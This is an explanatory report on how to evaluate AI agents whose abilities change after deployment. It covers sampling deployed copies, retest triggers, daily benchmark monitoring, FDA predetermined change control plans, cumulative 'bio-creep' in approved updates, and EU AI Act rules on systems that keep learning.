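To measure the distribution, the evaluator can group customers by kind of work and amount of use, then sample randomly within each group. With the sampled customers' permission, the evaluator copies each agent's state and gives every copy the same held-out tasks. For each domain, the report should give the median score and a low percentile, such as the score that nine in ten copies exceed.

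A small sample can easily miss the worst copies. If 5% of all copies have a serious fault, a random sample of 20 copies has only a 64% chance of including a faulty one. Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of 59 copies.

Test noise makes copies look more different than they are. If scores have a standard deviation of 8 points across copies and 5 points across repeated tests of the same copy, the true standard deviation between copies is about √(8² − 5²) = 6.2 points.

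Customers may refuse to share memories that contain private documents, and those who agree may not be typical. The evaluator can instead simulate several kinds of customer, each with its own stream of tasks. This avoids the privacy problem, but simulated customers are probably more consistent than real ones and will produce too little variation.

### Triggers for a new measurement

Testing System H after every task would cost far more than the work itself. A few triggers can cover most of the changes that matter:

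| Trigger | Why the old profile may be wrong | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Experience has doubled since the last full test | The system has had time to learn or forget | The full profile |
| The system reorganises its memory, edits its standing instructions or updates its weights | One edit can affect every kind of task | A small check set, then the full profile if scores move |
| The provider updates the model or harness | Old notes may not suit the new version | The full profile, with and without memory |
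| Users bring a new kind of task | The profile has no row for it | New held-out tasks of that kind |
| The score on the check set drops below a limit | Any of the changes above may have gone unnoticed | The check set again, then the full profile |

It makes sense to retest each time the number of completed tasks doubles, because many learning curves rise quickly at first and then flatten. Starting at 25 tasks, this schedule requires seven full tests by 1,600 tasks, while testing after every 25 tasks would require 64. The gaps eventually become very long, so the evaluator should also set a maximum time between tests.

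An agent may add a note in every session, so deciding which edits should trigger a new test takes some judgement. A note about one customer's address can wait for the next scheduled test, but an instruction that applies to every task should not.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) tested a single edit by comparing an agent that had edited itself with the unchanged version on held-out tasks, using 48 new random starting conditions per task. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts and the unchanged one 41.6%, with a 95% interval for the difference of 1.9 to 5.2 points. That interval reflects variation between tasks, so it is good evidence that this edit helped. Establishing how often the agent's edits help would require testing many of them.

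### GardenBench: the same small test every day

A check set has to be cheap enough to run often. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a public benchmark of about 100 short tasks in 11 groups, such as identifying birds in photographs, decoding ciphers and reading transit maps. The benchmark tests 16 models from seven companies, most of them daily and the expensive ones less often. A complete run costs about $50 and takes up to an hour.

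From 17 to 31 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. Scores moved enough from day to day to change the rankings, and GPT-5.5 was ahead on at least two days. No model steadily improved or declined.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite the fluctuations as a reason for continuous monitoring, but they did not test whether the fluctuations were larger than chance would produce. In a typical group of ten tasks, one answer changes the overall score by 0.9 points, almost the whole gap between the two leading models. The two DeepSeek models had the largest swings, but they took only the four text-based groups of tasks, where one answer changes the score by 2 to 5 points.

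A trial run in July came closer to detecting a real change. GPT-5.6 Sol's score reached almost 75% on 26 July and fell the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model since release. The update may have caused the drop, but one fall in a nine-day series is weak evidence. A larger change is easier to detect. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

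To set an alarm for a falling score, an evaluator has to know how much the score varies when nothing changes. Suppose its standard deviation from day to day is 2.5 points. An alarm set 5 points below the usual score would go off by chance about eight times a year. One set 7.5 points below would go off by chance about once every two years, but would respond slowly to a small decline. Averaging over seven days reduces the standard deviation to about 0.9 points if the daily errors are independent, so the alarm could then be set about 3 points below the usual score.

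GardenBench tests models without memory, so it can detect a provider's update but not a bad lesson in one customer's notes. To detect both, an evaluator can archive System H's memory at each full test and later run the check set twice on the current model, once with the archived memory and once with the current memory. Suppose the score was 72 at the last full test and is now 71 with the archived memory and 66 with the current memory. Changes to the memory then account for 5 of the 6 lost points, and the remaining point comes from the model update or from chance.

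The check set should be used only to raise alarms, because developers gradually adapt to a test they use repeatedly. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) addresses this problem for medical software, where good test data are scarce. Its method gives developers only coarse results, which limits how much their later changes can depend on the test data. The possible sequences of changes then form a tree, and the method limits the chance of approving an unacceptable change anywhere in it.

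### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators have dealt for longer than most AI evaluators with software that changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, and reviewed significant updates separately. It can now authorise a set of future changes together with the device, under a predetermined change control plan.

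The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and its expected frequency. It states whether software or people will make the change, and whether every device will change in the same way or differently for each clinic or patient.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks for each change, and how users will learn about it.
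- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests control the risks.

A manufacturer might plan to retrain its software on data from new patients of the same kind, or to add support for another make of scanner. If a change follows the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. A significant change outside the plan will probably need one. The guidance is not legally binding. The FDA's August 2025 version keeps the same three parts.

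System H would fit this scheme only in part. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, but an office agent may write almost any note. Its developer can't list the notes in advance, but can limit what the agent may edit and specify the tests that a changed copy must pass. The FDA similarly suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for automatic updates.

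### How small approved changes add up

A plan can test every update sensibly and still allow a slow decline. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. If each new drug only has to be about as good as the last, a long series of approvals can end with a drug that is clearly worse than the first.

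They simulated software that separates ill patients from healthy ones. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one improved. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measures switched roles with each update. Each update was acceptable by itself, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower than at the start.

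The table compares policies in that simulation and in a second one, where proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved.

| The policy compares each update with | Final sensitivity, declining proposals | Final sensitivity, mixed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
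| All approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the latest version allowed the decline in the first simulation, after about nine approved updates on average. Comparing only with the original prevented the decline but did badly in the second simulation, because an update could lose most of the earlier improvements and still look good next to the weak original. Comparing with all approved versions worked well in both simulations, and it limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds.

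The stricter policy delays some good updates. When every proposed update improved both measures by 4 points, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under this policy, compared with 77.1% when updates only had to match the latest version. Feng and colleagues warn that the stricter policy cannot limit errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

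The same problem applies to System H. If each of ten memory reorganisations lowers its coding score by half a point, no practical test will detect any single drop, but a comparison with the archived starting copy would show the total loss of 5 points. Readers are more likely to miss such a decline in a profile with many domains, because at least one other score will nearly always have improved.

US law partly protects against a moving reference. A manufacturer can get some new devices cleared by comparing them with an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the FDA says the comparison must use the version from before any changes under that plan. The changed version can become a reference only after the FDA clears it in a later application. This rule covers comparisons between devices, so it doesn't by itself stop one device from getting worse over successive updates.

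### When the test changes too

The simulations assumed a constant population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier error guarantees depend on this assumption and studies policies for changing populations. Evaluators often have to replace test tasks as patients or customers change. A higher score may then mean that the system has improved or that the new test is easier.

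FDA scientists separate the two in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) write S(M|D) for the score of model version M on test set D. For a new model and a new test set, they define

learning = S(new model | new test) − S(old model | new test)

potential = S(old model | old test) − S(old model | new test)

The change in the reported score is learning minus potential. Suppose the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the new test, learning is 0 and potential is −0.2, so the score rose only because the test got easier. If the old model still scores 0.6, learning is 0.2 and potential is 0, so the whole improvement comes from the model.

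Their third measure, retention, is a weighted average of the new model's scores on all earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones. In one simulation with X-ray images, they allowed only the last layer of a network to change as the patient population shifted. Over four updates, performance fell, retention stayed fairly stable, and learning stayed below potential. The network could not adapt well enough to the new patients, although it had not forgotten the earlier ones.

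To use these measures on an adapting system, an evaluator has to keep old copies of both the system and the tests. Memory files are easy to copy, but an evaluator often can't keep a copy of a model that only its provider can run.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems that learn after sale. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must have them assessed for conformity with the Act and reassessed after a "substantial modification". Under the original wording of *Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, changes from learning after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

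These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Data Protection Report (2026). The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products.

Other parts of the Act already apply, including its bans on certain uses of AI (since February 2025) and its duties for providers of general-purpose models (since August 2025). The Act also required companies to ensure their staff's knowledge of AI, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them only to support the development of that knowledge. None of these duties is a general requirement to retest an office agent whenever it has learned something.

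*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes two gaps that will remain when the high-risk rules apply. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. In its hospital example, one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the first system more accurate and stays within the system's declared plan. But the second system now receives estimates unlike those it was validated on. It may perform worse although nobody changed it, and testing either system alone could miss this.

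The other gap is that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment. The rule on substantial modifications compares a changed system with an assessed starting point, so it is hard to apply without one. Schnurr also notes that providers of high-risk systems can choose how broadly to define their initial assessment. With a broader definition, more later changes are allowed without a new assessment.

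### Abilities that appear after release

Developers usually run their main capability tests before release, when no customer's copy has accumulated any experience. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues criticise model cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, as one-time evaluations that miss later changes. If a system learns while in use, a pre-release test may be accurate when it is run but underestimate what the system can do a year later.

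Suppose a developer adds extra safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of hazardous tasks, and a fresh copy completes 38%. If practice on related work adds 15 percentage points, an experienced copy would score 53%, above the threshold, without a new release. Users can also add tools or share notes that work well, so the ability may spread to other copies much faster than it first developed.

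Safety policies at leading labs have included triggers for retesting, but these mainly cover changes made by the developer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features. A new memory feature could qualify. Memory that a system gradually builds up for one customer fits less well, because OpenAI changes nothing when the new ability appears.

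The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Such a time limit would at least prompt another test, but the test would reveal abilities that depend on memory only if the testers gave the model a well-filled memory, which neither policy explicitly required. A system card should therefore state how much experience the tested copies had. If it gives no figure, readers should assume that the tests used fresh copies.

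A developer can partly anticipate later abilities by letting several copies practise harmless tasks that need the same skills, then testing frozen copies on the hazardous tasks at several points during the practice. Another set of copies can start with notes written by experts, which shows how capable the system might become with good notes but without months of practice. If even those copies stay well below the limit, the release decision has better support. The experts may still miss something that a system finds by itself, as when GPT-6 Astra found the overpowered card in Epoch AI's board game.
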